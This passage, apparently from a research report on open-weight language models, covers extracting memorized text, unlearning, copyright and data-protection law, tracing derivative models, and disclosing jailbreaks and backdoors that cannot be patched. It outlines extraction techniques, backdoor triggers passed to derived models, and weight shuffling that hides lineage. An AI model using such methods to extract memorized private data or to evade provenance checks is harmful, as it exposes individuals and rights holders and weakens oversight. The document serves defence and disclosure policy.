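The researchers then tried to extract the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave it "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line, and had it search for the most likely continuation 50 tokens at a time, using its own earlier output as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The code was about 100 lines long. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case and note that there are easier ways to pirate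 a book.

Their main method probably misses some memorized text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An exact-match test also misses a passage if the model changes one word. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the exact wording had no chance of appearing, but versions within five small edits had a combined probability of 86%. Looser matching needs some protection against coincidences, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes setting the threshold using text that was not in the training data.

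These results should concern anyone releasing weights, because extraction methods keep improving while released weights stay the same. A developer could test a model with the best method available, find very little memorized text, release the model, and learn a year later that it had memorized much more.

### Personal data

The best-known evidence on personal data comes from GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2019. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they had generated a large amount of text with it, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were. Sixteen of the 604 contained contact details of private individuals.

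That number is weak evidence of how much personal data a current model holds, because GPT-2 is small and old, and the team could only confirm what it happened to generate. The study does show that a model can memorize details about people who are not famous. Book studies are a poor guide to this risk because famous books appear online many times, whereas a private email may appear once. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so most such emails are probably safe, but a low average doesn't help a sender or novelist whose text has been memorized.

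### Do fine-tuned and quantized copies keep the text?

Fine-tuning can make memorized text easier to extract. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service to weaken the chat training that discouraged recitation. The model then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Alder-Claims may similarly be more likely than Alder to complete the old email, even though the insurance company never saw that email.

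Researchers dispute how much text fine-tuning can expose. The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned three models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, and reported recovering as much as 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. The paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts that contained a detailed summary of the excerpt. It also lacked control experiments to show how many matches would occur by chance. Cooper does accept the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction.

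Suppose quantization, which rounds the weights, lowers each token's probability from 0.98 to 0.97. Over 50 tokens, *q*, the chance of an exact copy in one attempt, falls from 36% to 22%, so someone needs 19 attempts instead of 11 for a 99% chance of getting one. The loss would have to be much larger to protect anyone. These figures are only an illustration, and rounding affects some tokens far more than others, but a quantized copy that works well on ordinary text has probably kept much of what the original memorized.

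### Can a model forget?

In a simple form of unlearning, the developer trains Alder to give the email's tokens lower probabilities, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. If that works, *q* for the telephone number falls close to zero in Alder 1.1, and ordinary prompts no longer produce the telephone number.

That helps people who use Alder 1.1 as released, but the number may still be in the weights. Zingg and colleagues' warning that unlearning can merely hide a vulnerability applies here too. In 2024 a team led from Pennsylvania State University tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. These methods change the weights only slightly, so quantization, which rounds the weights, can give many of them the same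 values they would have had without unlearning. Alder's hobbyist could therefore undo much of the developer's repair just by quantizing the model to make the file smaller.

Retraining from scratch is more dependable for memorized text than for jailbreaks, because the developer knows what to leave out. But the developer has to find every copy. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few passages from one such book. Those passages were famous quotations that had probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

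Neither method changes the copies of Alder already in circulation, and publishing Alder 1.1 may even draw attention to the memorized text in them. Someone with both versions can generate passages with the old one and calculate how likely each passage is under the new one. If a passage has become much less likely, it may be one the developer wanted to remove. Attackers can similarly use a public software fix to locate the original vulnerability.

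### Do the weights contain the text in law?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). The Board rejected, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a trained model falls outside data protection law because it holds only statistical patterns. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in the training data or extract their data through queries.

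The Board also distinguishes between a model that only a company's employees can use and one that is open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods of attack. By that reasoning, Alder might count as anonymous while people can use it only through a well-filtered chat page, but lose that status once its developer publishes the weights.

The copyright question is whether weights that can reproduce a work are a copy of it. Two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

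On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics by nine German authors and repeated large parts of them in answer to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*).

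A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' copyright claim over Stable Diffusion's weights. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes the issue as whether Stability AI infringed copyright by importing and distributing the model in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

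The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show the Munich court that the model output lyrics, while Getty never argued in London that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that Getty argued instead that, under the statute, an article can infringe without containing a copy. An English court that heard evidence like the Harry Potter extraction might reach a different conclusion about a different model.

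Both rulings went to appeal. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* described the OpenAI ruling as still under appeal after the end of July 2026. The judge in Getty's case gave permission to appeal because no UK court had considered the question before, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026. A win for Getty would matter most for downloadable models because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, only the downloadable version brings weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad.

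The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. The Munich judges had mentioned a pending Hungarian case, *Like Company v Google*, as a chance for the EU court to clarify the law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions are advisory, recommended that the court decline to answer the two questions about training. One of his reasons was that there is no evidence Google trained its models on the claimant's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discusses training anyway but warns that some of his views on it are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

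In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they don't much like that outcome. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B might count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Stability AI, in copyright cases.

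A court ruling that a model's weights contain infringing copies of the books it memorized would be expensive for the developer of an open-weight model. Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, and Cooper and colleagues note that each download could count as distributing every book the model has memorized. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. The developer could still argue fair use, which permits some copying without consent, but Cooper and colleagues think this defense is harder to make when the model itself is the product.

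### What a request or an injunction can demand

Suppose the email's sender asks Alder's developer to erase her telephone number. If the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to erasure, the developer can delete the email from its stored training data and replace any copy of Alder that it still runs. If it has made her personal data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who handle the data that she wants their copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on cost and available technology, and the developer does not have to succeed. The EDPB says that authorities may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, and also the model itself if lesser measures are not enough and the order is proportionate.

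The closest example of an injunction comes from GEMA's second case, against the music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that on 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Suno runs its model as a service, so it can switch off access or replace the weights. If a court made the same order against Alder's developer, the developer could stop hosting the model but could not delete the insurance company's copy.

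None of the defendants in these cases was a hub. Under EU law, a host is generally not liable for an illegal file uploaded by a user unless it learns that the file is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. A hub that receives a valid complaint about Alder can delete the page and any uploads with the same hash, but this would not remove the hobbyist's quantized version, which has a different hash.

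Deployers can also face legal demands. Before a company deploys someone else's model, the EDPB expects it to make an appropriate check on whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build the model. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use such systems. The insurance company could add a filter that blocks the telephone number or a song's lyrics, which might satisfy an order about Alder-Claims's answers to customers. An order against storing the text, like the one in Munich, would probably require the company to delete or replace the weights.

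The GDPR does not apply to someone who runs Alder at home for purely personal purposes. It probably does apply to the hobbyist, because she published her version. The sender could ask her to take it down, but would first have to know about it.

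## How can anyone tell which models carry a known flaw?

Anyone who wants to warn the hobbyist about a flaw in Alder must first find out that her file came from Alder. Her page may not mention Alder, and her file has a different name and hash from the developer's. Someone investigating a flaw in a popular model may face this problem with thousands of files.

### The lineage graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating all public models as one graph. Each model is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from each parent to every model derived from it. A merged model has an arrow from each of its parents. A warning about one model should reach all its descendants, meaning every model reachable from it by following the arrows.

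The direction of the arrows matters because a flaw can pass from a model to those made from it, but not back. If someone poisoned the insurance company's old letters, Alder-Claims has the backdoor and the hobbyist's copy probably does too, but Alder and the models other people made from it do not. If a jailbreak works on Alder, all of these models may be vulnerable to it.

A search for affected models could go like this:

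1. Identify the exact file that has the flaw, by its revision and hash, because one name can cover several versions.
2. Test that file's known parents, and keep going up the graph until a model passes. The earliest affected model is where the rest of the search begins.
3. Follow the declared links down from that model. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a parent in an optional field that nobody verifies.
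4. Add relatives that declared no link, using evidence such as similar weights.
5. Test a sample of the models found.
6. Label each model affected, unaffected or unknown.

### How missing links add up

Suppose each derivative has a 60% chance of declaring its parent. A search that starts at Alder and follows declared links then finds 60% of Alder's children. It finds a grandchild only if both the grandchild and its parent declared their parents, which happens 36% of the time. In the third generation, it finds 0.6³, or about 22%.

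The real rate is lower than the 60% used for illustration. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about a base model in only 25.8% of them. The rate was 45.7% for the most-downloaded fifth and below 12% for the least-downloaded two-fifths. Few of the repositories without this information can hold original models, which have no base model to list, because the team classes 99.6% of the hub's models as fine-tuned.

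| Share of models that declare a parent | Children found | Grandchildren found | Third generation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (illustration) | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 45.7% (most-downloaded fifth) | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| 25.8% (all repositories) | 26% | 7% | 2% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. People tend to build on popular models, which have better records, so links in the middle of a chain are more likely to be recorded than the average suggests. Many chains are also short. Horwitz and colleagues found that 55% of the language models whose lineage they could trace were one step from the original, and just over 5% were at least five steps away. But a chain with a missing link looks shorter than it is, or doesn't appear at all.

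A completed field can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues report that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models they identified had disappeared from the hub. Runway's deleted page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone accounted for 3,038 broken references. A search can still match the old name, but nobody would see a warning posted on the parent's page.

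There are conflicting counts of how many models have a model card, the page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% of Hugging Face models have no card, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67.04%. A card does not necessarily name the model's parent, so the counts of declared parents better indicate what a search would find.

### Why few people trace lineage

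*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., July 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users said they trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Even fewer, 13.6% and 14.3%, use dedicated tools to do so, and they complained that the tools are not robust.

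The most common obstacle, reported by 54.0% of producers and 42.1% of consumers, was that the information is scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and research papers. Undocumented base models came next, reported by 40.0% of producers and 45.3% of consumers. Respondents also had trouble separating several rounds of fine-tuning, merging and compression, and had no standard format for recording them. Producers cause some of these problems themselves. Only 22% said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always gets in the way of documentation.

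Respondents who suspect a flaw in a parent model mostly test their own model's behavior instead of tracing which models depend on which. That is sensible for a company with two models to check, but it doesn't help people further down the chain. The survey is small, and only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers the team contacted took part. If people who care about lineage were more willing to answer, tracing is even rarer than the survey suggests.

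### Finding undeclared relatives

The weights of a fine-tuned or quantized model stay close to its parent's, so comparing weights can reveal a link that nobody declared. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of weights taken from the same positions in two models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool could probably connect the hobbyist's file to Alder.

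In its main test, the tool chose the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models scored, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. As with Microsoft's backdoor scanner, though, a test this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 2%. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer parent to 48 layers.

The tool's database holds 37 original models, so a scan might show that the hobbyist's file descends from Alder but not that it came through Alder-Claims. If the flaw is a backdoor in Alder-Claims, someone would have to compare the hobbyist's file with Alder-Claims directly.

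A similarity score is hard to interpret by itself. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

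*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact way to test whether two models were trained independently. The units inside a layer can be in any order without affecting the model's answers. If two models were trained independently from different random starting weights, unit 17 in one should be no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit. The test shuffles the first model's units at random 99 times and compares each shuffled version, as well as the original, with the second model. If the models are independent, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar to the second model than all 99 shuffled versions are. Faster versions of the test can produce far smaller probabilities.

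The team applied these tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the Llama-7B design, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The tests linked Llama 2 to a descendant that had gone through another 750 billion tokens of training. Comparing the models' predictions worked much less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of some independently trained models did.

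Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first matches corresponding units. It withstands shuffling, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score that neither shuffling nor rescaling changes. In a trial on public models, the score separated three relatives of LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models of the same design.

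Tan and colleagues also proposed shuffling and rescaling, as a disguise to defend models against inherited jailbreaks. A company that uses the disguise for this legitimate purpose could make its model harder to find when someone needs to warn its users.

These comparisons don't show which of two related models came first, but for public models the upload date usually does. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships. By combining dates with distances between weights, they recovered 79% to 85% of the links in three families of models.

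Dates and weights may both be unavailable when a company offers a derivative only through an API. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's parent from the probabilities that models give to chosen pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the training examples, and the model's own children inherit part of the increase. In 25 small family trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less for random guessing. But that result required the fine-tuning examples. The method also assumes that the investigator knows the possible training tasks and that no model is missing from the tree, which is rarely true on a public hub. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also work from outside the model, but they are expensive to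 run and need part of the developer's training record.

*Semantic fingerprinting* fills in a model's missing metadata without using its weights. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained classifiers on the names of the settings in a model's configuration file and on its tags on the hub. Quantizing a model, for example, adds settings that its parent lacks. The classifiers predict five fields: licence, method of derivation, task, model type and training library. They predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task 91.3%.

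The parent is not one of the five fields, so the method might show that the hobbyist's file is a quantized copy but not which model it is a copy of. The method is more useful once the links are known. By predicting missing derivation methods, the team raised the number of chains with a known sequence of steps from 31,795 to 131,788. An investigator could use the predicted derivation methods to decide which tests to run, though some of the predictions will be wrong.

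### Merges and distilled models

Methods that look for a single parent cannot describe a merge. According to *AttnDiff* (2026), a merged model can carry a mixture of its parents' fingerprints, which makes it harder to trace to every parent. The parents are also often fine-tunes of the same original model, so they look much alike. When Bin Adil and Aamir scanned AlphaMonarch-7B, whose ancestors all derive from Mistral, their tool found the right family but could not detect that merging was involved.

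An investigator who already has a list of possible parents can estimate how much each contributed to a merged model. Each merged weight is roughly a weighted sum of the parents' weights, so software can search for the shares that best reproduce the merged weights. For Monarch-7B, one tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 that the model's maker had published. If the list omits a real parent, the tool may identify more distant ancestors as parents instead.

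Merged models are sometimes better documented than other uploads. Horwitz and colleagues found that many merges are made with a few popular programs, which usually list the parent models in the model card.

Distilled models are even harder to trace. Their weights start from scratch, so comparing them with the teacher's weights reveals no connection, and the test by Zhu and colleagues classifies teacher and student as independent. Yet some backdoors can pass from teacher to student through distillation. Investigators mostly depend on developers' disclosures to find which models were distilled from a flawed one.

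### Testing the relatives

Shared ancestry is a reason to test a model, but it does not prove that the model has the flaw. Many jailbreaks that work on a parent model also work on models derived from it, but others fail, and even two 4-bit copies of the same model can refuse different requests. Models with no common ancestor can also share a flaw if their developers trained them on the same poisoned or private text. When a flaw comes from a dataset, the search should therefore include every model trained on it, whether or not the models are related.

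Suppose a search finds 1,000 descendants of Alder, and investigators can test only ten, chosen at random. If 30% of the descendants have the flaw, the chance that all ten pass is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If 5% have it, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten passes are therefore good evidence against a widespread flaw but weak evidence against a rare one. Either way, the 990 untested models should keep the label "unknown".

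Testing a random sample of models is the best way to estimate how far a flaw has spread, but testing the most-used models first may protect more people. A model's descendants can together be used more than the original. In the graph by Horwitz and colleagues, half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

An "unaffected" label should give the file's hash and describe the test. Otherwise a deployer may apply it to a different quantized copy, or assume it covers rewordings of the jailbreak that nobody tried.

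### Records made at release

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if models came with reliable records. The simplest record is the parent tag, where the uploader names the model theirs was built from. It takes seconds to fill in, but it doesn't prove that the named parent is the real one.

A *digital signature* is harder to fake. The publisher calculates a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of the secret key signed them, so checking it would expose a tampered copy of Alder that a stranger presented as the original. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, because Alder's developer could sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor. Quantization changes the files, so the developer's signature would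 not match the hobbyist's copy. She could sign her own file, but that would only show that it came from her.

An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) lists what went into a model, such as its parents, datasets and licences, in a form that programs can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing the components of ordinary software, now have fields for AI models. If every derivative came with an AIBOM containing its parent's hash, a program could find Alder's declared descendants in minutes. But an AIBOM doesn't prove that its statements are true, and a program cannot fill in information that the uploader never gave.

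For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to generate bills of materials in the CycloneDX format for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the required basic structure, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. 39% named a dataset, and 211 (0.2%) had a meaningful description of the model. Some gaps may exist because the software missed information on a model's page.

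A list made during training can offer stronger evidence. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that records the datasets and computing environment as training happens, then signs the record along with the relevant hashes. Someone who trusts the system can be more confident about how the model was made, but not that its data was harmless.

In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of producers and 34.7% of consumers expected resistance to mandatory use of SPDX's AI format. Producers worried about the work of tracking every source, and consumers worried that automatic tools would produce inaccurate lists.

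The survey team recommends recording a model's origins during development, so that documenting them isn't a separate task. For instance, fine-tuning and quantization programs could write the parent model's hash into each new model's files by default. A hobbyist would then have a record of where her model came from unless she deliberately removed it. Horwitz and colleagues doubt that forcing people to document their models will work, and point out that new rules would not help with the millions of undocumented models already online.

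## What can disclosure achieve when the model cannot be fixed?

Someone who has traced a flaw through Alder's descendants must still decide whom to tell, how much to say, and when. For ordinary software, coordinated disclosure covers all three decisions, and keeping the flaw private at first is acceptable because the private period ends with a fix. Alder's developer cannot send a fix to copies that people have already downloaded, so keeping the flaw private needs some other justification.

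### Who can still act on a report

The insurance company can filter what reaches Alder-Claims, stop the model from approving payments, or switch to another model. It has to reproduce the flaw in its own product to choose sensibly, so being told only that Alder has a weakness doesn't help it much.

Alder's developer can repair its own hosted copy, try to keep the flaw out of its next model, and change what it says Alder is for. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists redefining a model's purpose among the possible responses to a fault, alongside retraining it and changing its architecture. The developer might add to Alder's page that the model is unsuitable for reading documents from strangers. The weights would stay the same, but a company choosing a model next month would know not to have Alder read its repair bills.

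After a disclosure, a model hub can label the model's page or take it down, which slows the spread of new copies. Researchers also learn which defences fail, ideally before other developers adopt them.

The person whose telephone number Alder memorized may gain the most from a report. She can ask for erasure or seek damages, but she can also change her number, so that the one Alder continues to output no longer reaches her. The owner of a memorized password or access key can cancel it in minutes. Cancelling it protects against every copy of the model, including copies nobody knows about, but only for that one secret. These remedies work only if somebody tells the person affected, and they don't help someone whose medical history is in the weights.

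### When publishing helps attackers more

A public report also reaches people who want to exploit the flaw. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon have found it themselves, or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if an adequate protection exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

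Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people debating the publication of AI research had borrowed their conclusions from computer security. Disclosing a software vulnerability often favours the defenders, but that depends heavily on how easily the vendor can fix it. Master-keyed locks, for example, are hard to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make a building's master key from one ordinary key and the lock it opens. An intruder needed little more than blank keys and a file, while the building's owner would have had to replace the locks.

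A small calculation shows how much the ease of fixing matters. Suppose attackers who know a secret jailbreak use it successfully ten times a month against products built on Alder. If someone publishes it, more people will try it, but some deployers will block it. Publication reduces the harm only if

attempts after publication × (1 − share blocked) < successful attacks before publication

The figures below are invented. The 18% comes from the earlier example of an update to Alder.

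| What the finder publishes | Attempts a month | Share blocked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Full method, hosted model | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| Full method, open-weight model | 30 | 18% | 24.6 |
| Warning without the method, open-weight model | 12 | 18% | 9.8 |

The same publication cuts attacks on the hosted model by 70% but more than doubles them on the open-weight one. Deployers of the open-weight model would have to block two-thirds of attempts to keep successful attacks at their level before publication. Publishing a warning without the method leaves that level roughly unchanged here, but the result depends on how many attackers can work out the method from the warning and on whether deployers can protect themselves without it.

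The calculation leaves out attackers with their own copies of Alder, who don't need the jailbreak.

### How much detail to reveal

For a jailbreak, the finder can publish the affected versions, the general type of trick, and how often it worked in tests. The finder can send the exact prompts privately to the developer and to companies that run Alder in public products, which need them to test their filters. Keeping the prompts private works well if the jailbreak relies on an odd string of characters, which nobody could guess from a description, but not for the scene from a novel, because a one-line description is enough to use that trick. If a trick is already on web forums, withholding the prompts mainly hinders defenders.

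The attacker who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, and the victims don't. Whoever finds the backdoor should therefore publish the poisoned file's name and hash, and a description of what the backdoor does, as soon as possible. Deployers also need the trigger, to search their logs for it and to test derivatives whose hashes differ. But publishing the trigger lets other people use the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that makes an agent run commands, anyone could put that phrase on a web page. It seems reasonable to withhold the trigger for a few days while the hub removes the file and large deployers switch to a clean one. The case for delay is weaker if the trigger is a date or a long conversation, because ordinary use could set off the backdoor at any time.

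A public report should never include a *memorized private record* or the opening words that extract it. The finder should first tell the person concerned, then the developer and, where the law gives it a role, the data protection authority. The public can still learn that Alder recites private emails, how the finder tested for this, and how often it happened. Replacing the telephone number with its hash would not be safe, because there are only ten million seven-digit numbers and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match.

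### Hardware that nobody could patch

Makers of phones and games consoles have faced a similar problem for years. A device's boot ROM contains the first code that runs when the device starts. The manufacturer builds this code into the chip, so no software update can rewrite it.

On 27 September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in iPhones from the 4S to the X, including the iPhone 8, which Apple was still selling. The same day, *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), by the security company Trail of Bits, urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to an iPhone with an A12 chip or later, in which Apple had already fixed the flaw. It also recommended a passcode with letters as well as digits. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps coordinate responses to vulnerabilities, published an advisory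 83 days after the exploit. In it, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

Companies that extract data from phones, often for the police, adopted the checkm8 exploit. Afonin (2021), in *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE*, describes it as widely accepted in that business, though he was writing for a company that sells such a tool. He adds that checkm8 could not break a passcode. Apple also hardened the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects encryption keys, on the newest of the affected phones.

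The Nintendo Switch case shows how a private period before disclosure can end early. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) reported a boot ROM flaw in the NVIDIA chips used in the Switch and other devices, and proposed no solution for devices already sold. Temkin planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or sooner if another group released an exploit. One group was already saying it would sell access to an exploit. Temkin argued that prompt publication would let owners judge their own risk, instead of leaving knowledge of the flaw to people with exploits.

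The flaw became public before the June date. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported on 23 April that Temkin had released working code. A second team, fail0verflow, had planned to keep what seemed to be the same flaw private for 90 days, until 25 April, but someone else published it first, according to a team post quoted in Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip*. Because so many people already knew of the flaw, a longer silence would mainly have kept device owners from learning about it.

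In June 2026 a company called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a boot ROM exploit for Apple's A12 and A13 chips. The company had coordinated the release with Apple and advised users to move to newer hardware, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. The iPhones that Trail of Bits had recommended in 2019 all contained one of those chips. Trail of Bits' advice was sound at the time, but the replacement phones had their own unfixable flaw, which was not yet publicly known. A deployer that abandons Alder for another model takes the same risk.

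9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) describes an allegation by the data-extraction company Magnet Forensics that usbliter8 came from secret work by an engineer whose placement there ended in November 2024. If the allegation is true, at least one company could use the flaw about 19 months before phone owners heard of it.

The Switch is a fairly close match for a jailbreak on a downloaded model. Many of the people who wanted the exploit owned the console and hoped to run their own software on it, so they had no reason to want a fix. In other respects, these hardware flaws were easier to live with than a flaw in Alder:

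- An attacker needs the phone in his hands, and checkm8 has to run again after every restart, as Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* notes. Someone attacking the insurance company's chat page needs only an internet connection.
- Apple could still update the rest of the software on affected phones. Alder's developer has no such access to other people's copies.
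- Phone owners could check a short list of models. The hobbyist's users may not know that their file descends from Alder.
- Old phones break, and their owners replace them. Weights don't wear out, and people can make new copies and derivatives for as long as they like.

Apple could also correct a specific error in the design of its next chip, whereas Alder's developer may train a new model and find that the jailbreak still works.

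### How long to wait

A short private period before publication can be useful even without a patch. Deployers who hear early can have a filter running before attackers learn the method, the hub can prepare a label, and someone can write an advisory that non-specialists will understand. Talking to the vendor does not guarantee any of this. Apple had advance notice of the usbliter8 exploit, but a day after publication Apple had issued no advisory and the exploit had no CVE identifier, according to Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*.

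The secret also becomes harder to keep as more deployers learn it. If each of 50 deployers independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 40%.

A long private period is harder to defend. The usual 90 days give the vendor time to write and test a patch, but in Alder's case most of that time might pass with nobody working on anything. Meanwhile, companies would keep building products on Alder and hobbyists would keep copying the flaw into new derivatives, unaware of a problem that somebody could have warned them about.

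These considerations suggest delaying the warning only while a named party is preparing a specific protection. The finder has a reason to wait ten days if the insurance company is testing a filter and expects to finish by then, but not if the developer only says it is looking into the matter. Training Alder 2 doesn't justify a delay either, because it wouldn't protect anyone using Alder now. The wait should end when the protection is ready, when work on it stalls, or when someone else publishes the flaw. Temkin's plan already included the last condition.

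A serious objection to the rule is that secrecy also keeps the flaw from attackers who haven't found it, and this benefit lasts indefinitely if no patch is coming, so the finder should never publish. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the method than to withhold the warning, because a deployer can stop using Alder for sensitive work without knowing the exact prompt. The warning does some harm, since some attackers will rediscover the method once they know it exists, but deployers who never hear of the flaw cannot protect themselves.

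### Getting one report to everyone who can act

A report about an open-weight model may need to reach the developer, several deployers, a hub, and the makers of other models with the same flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found them poorly suited to reaching so many recipients. The systems belong to AI companies, security organisations and public databases, and their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, which a recipient needs to know to decide how quickly to act.

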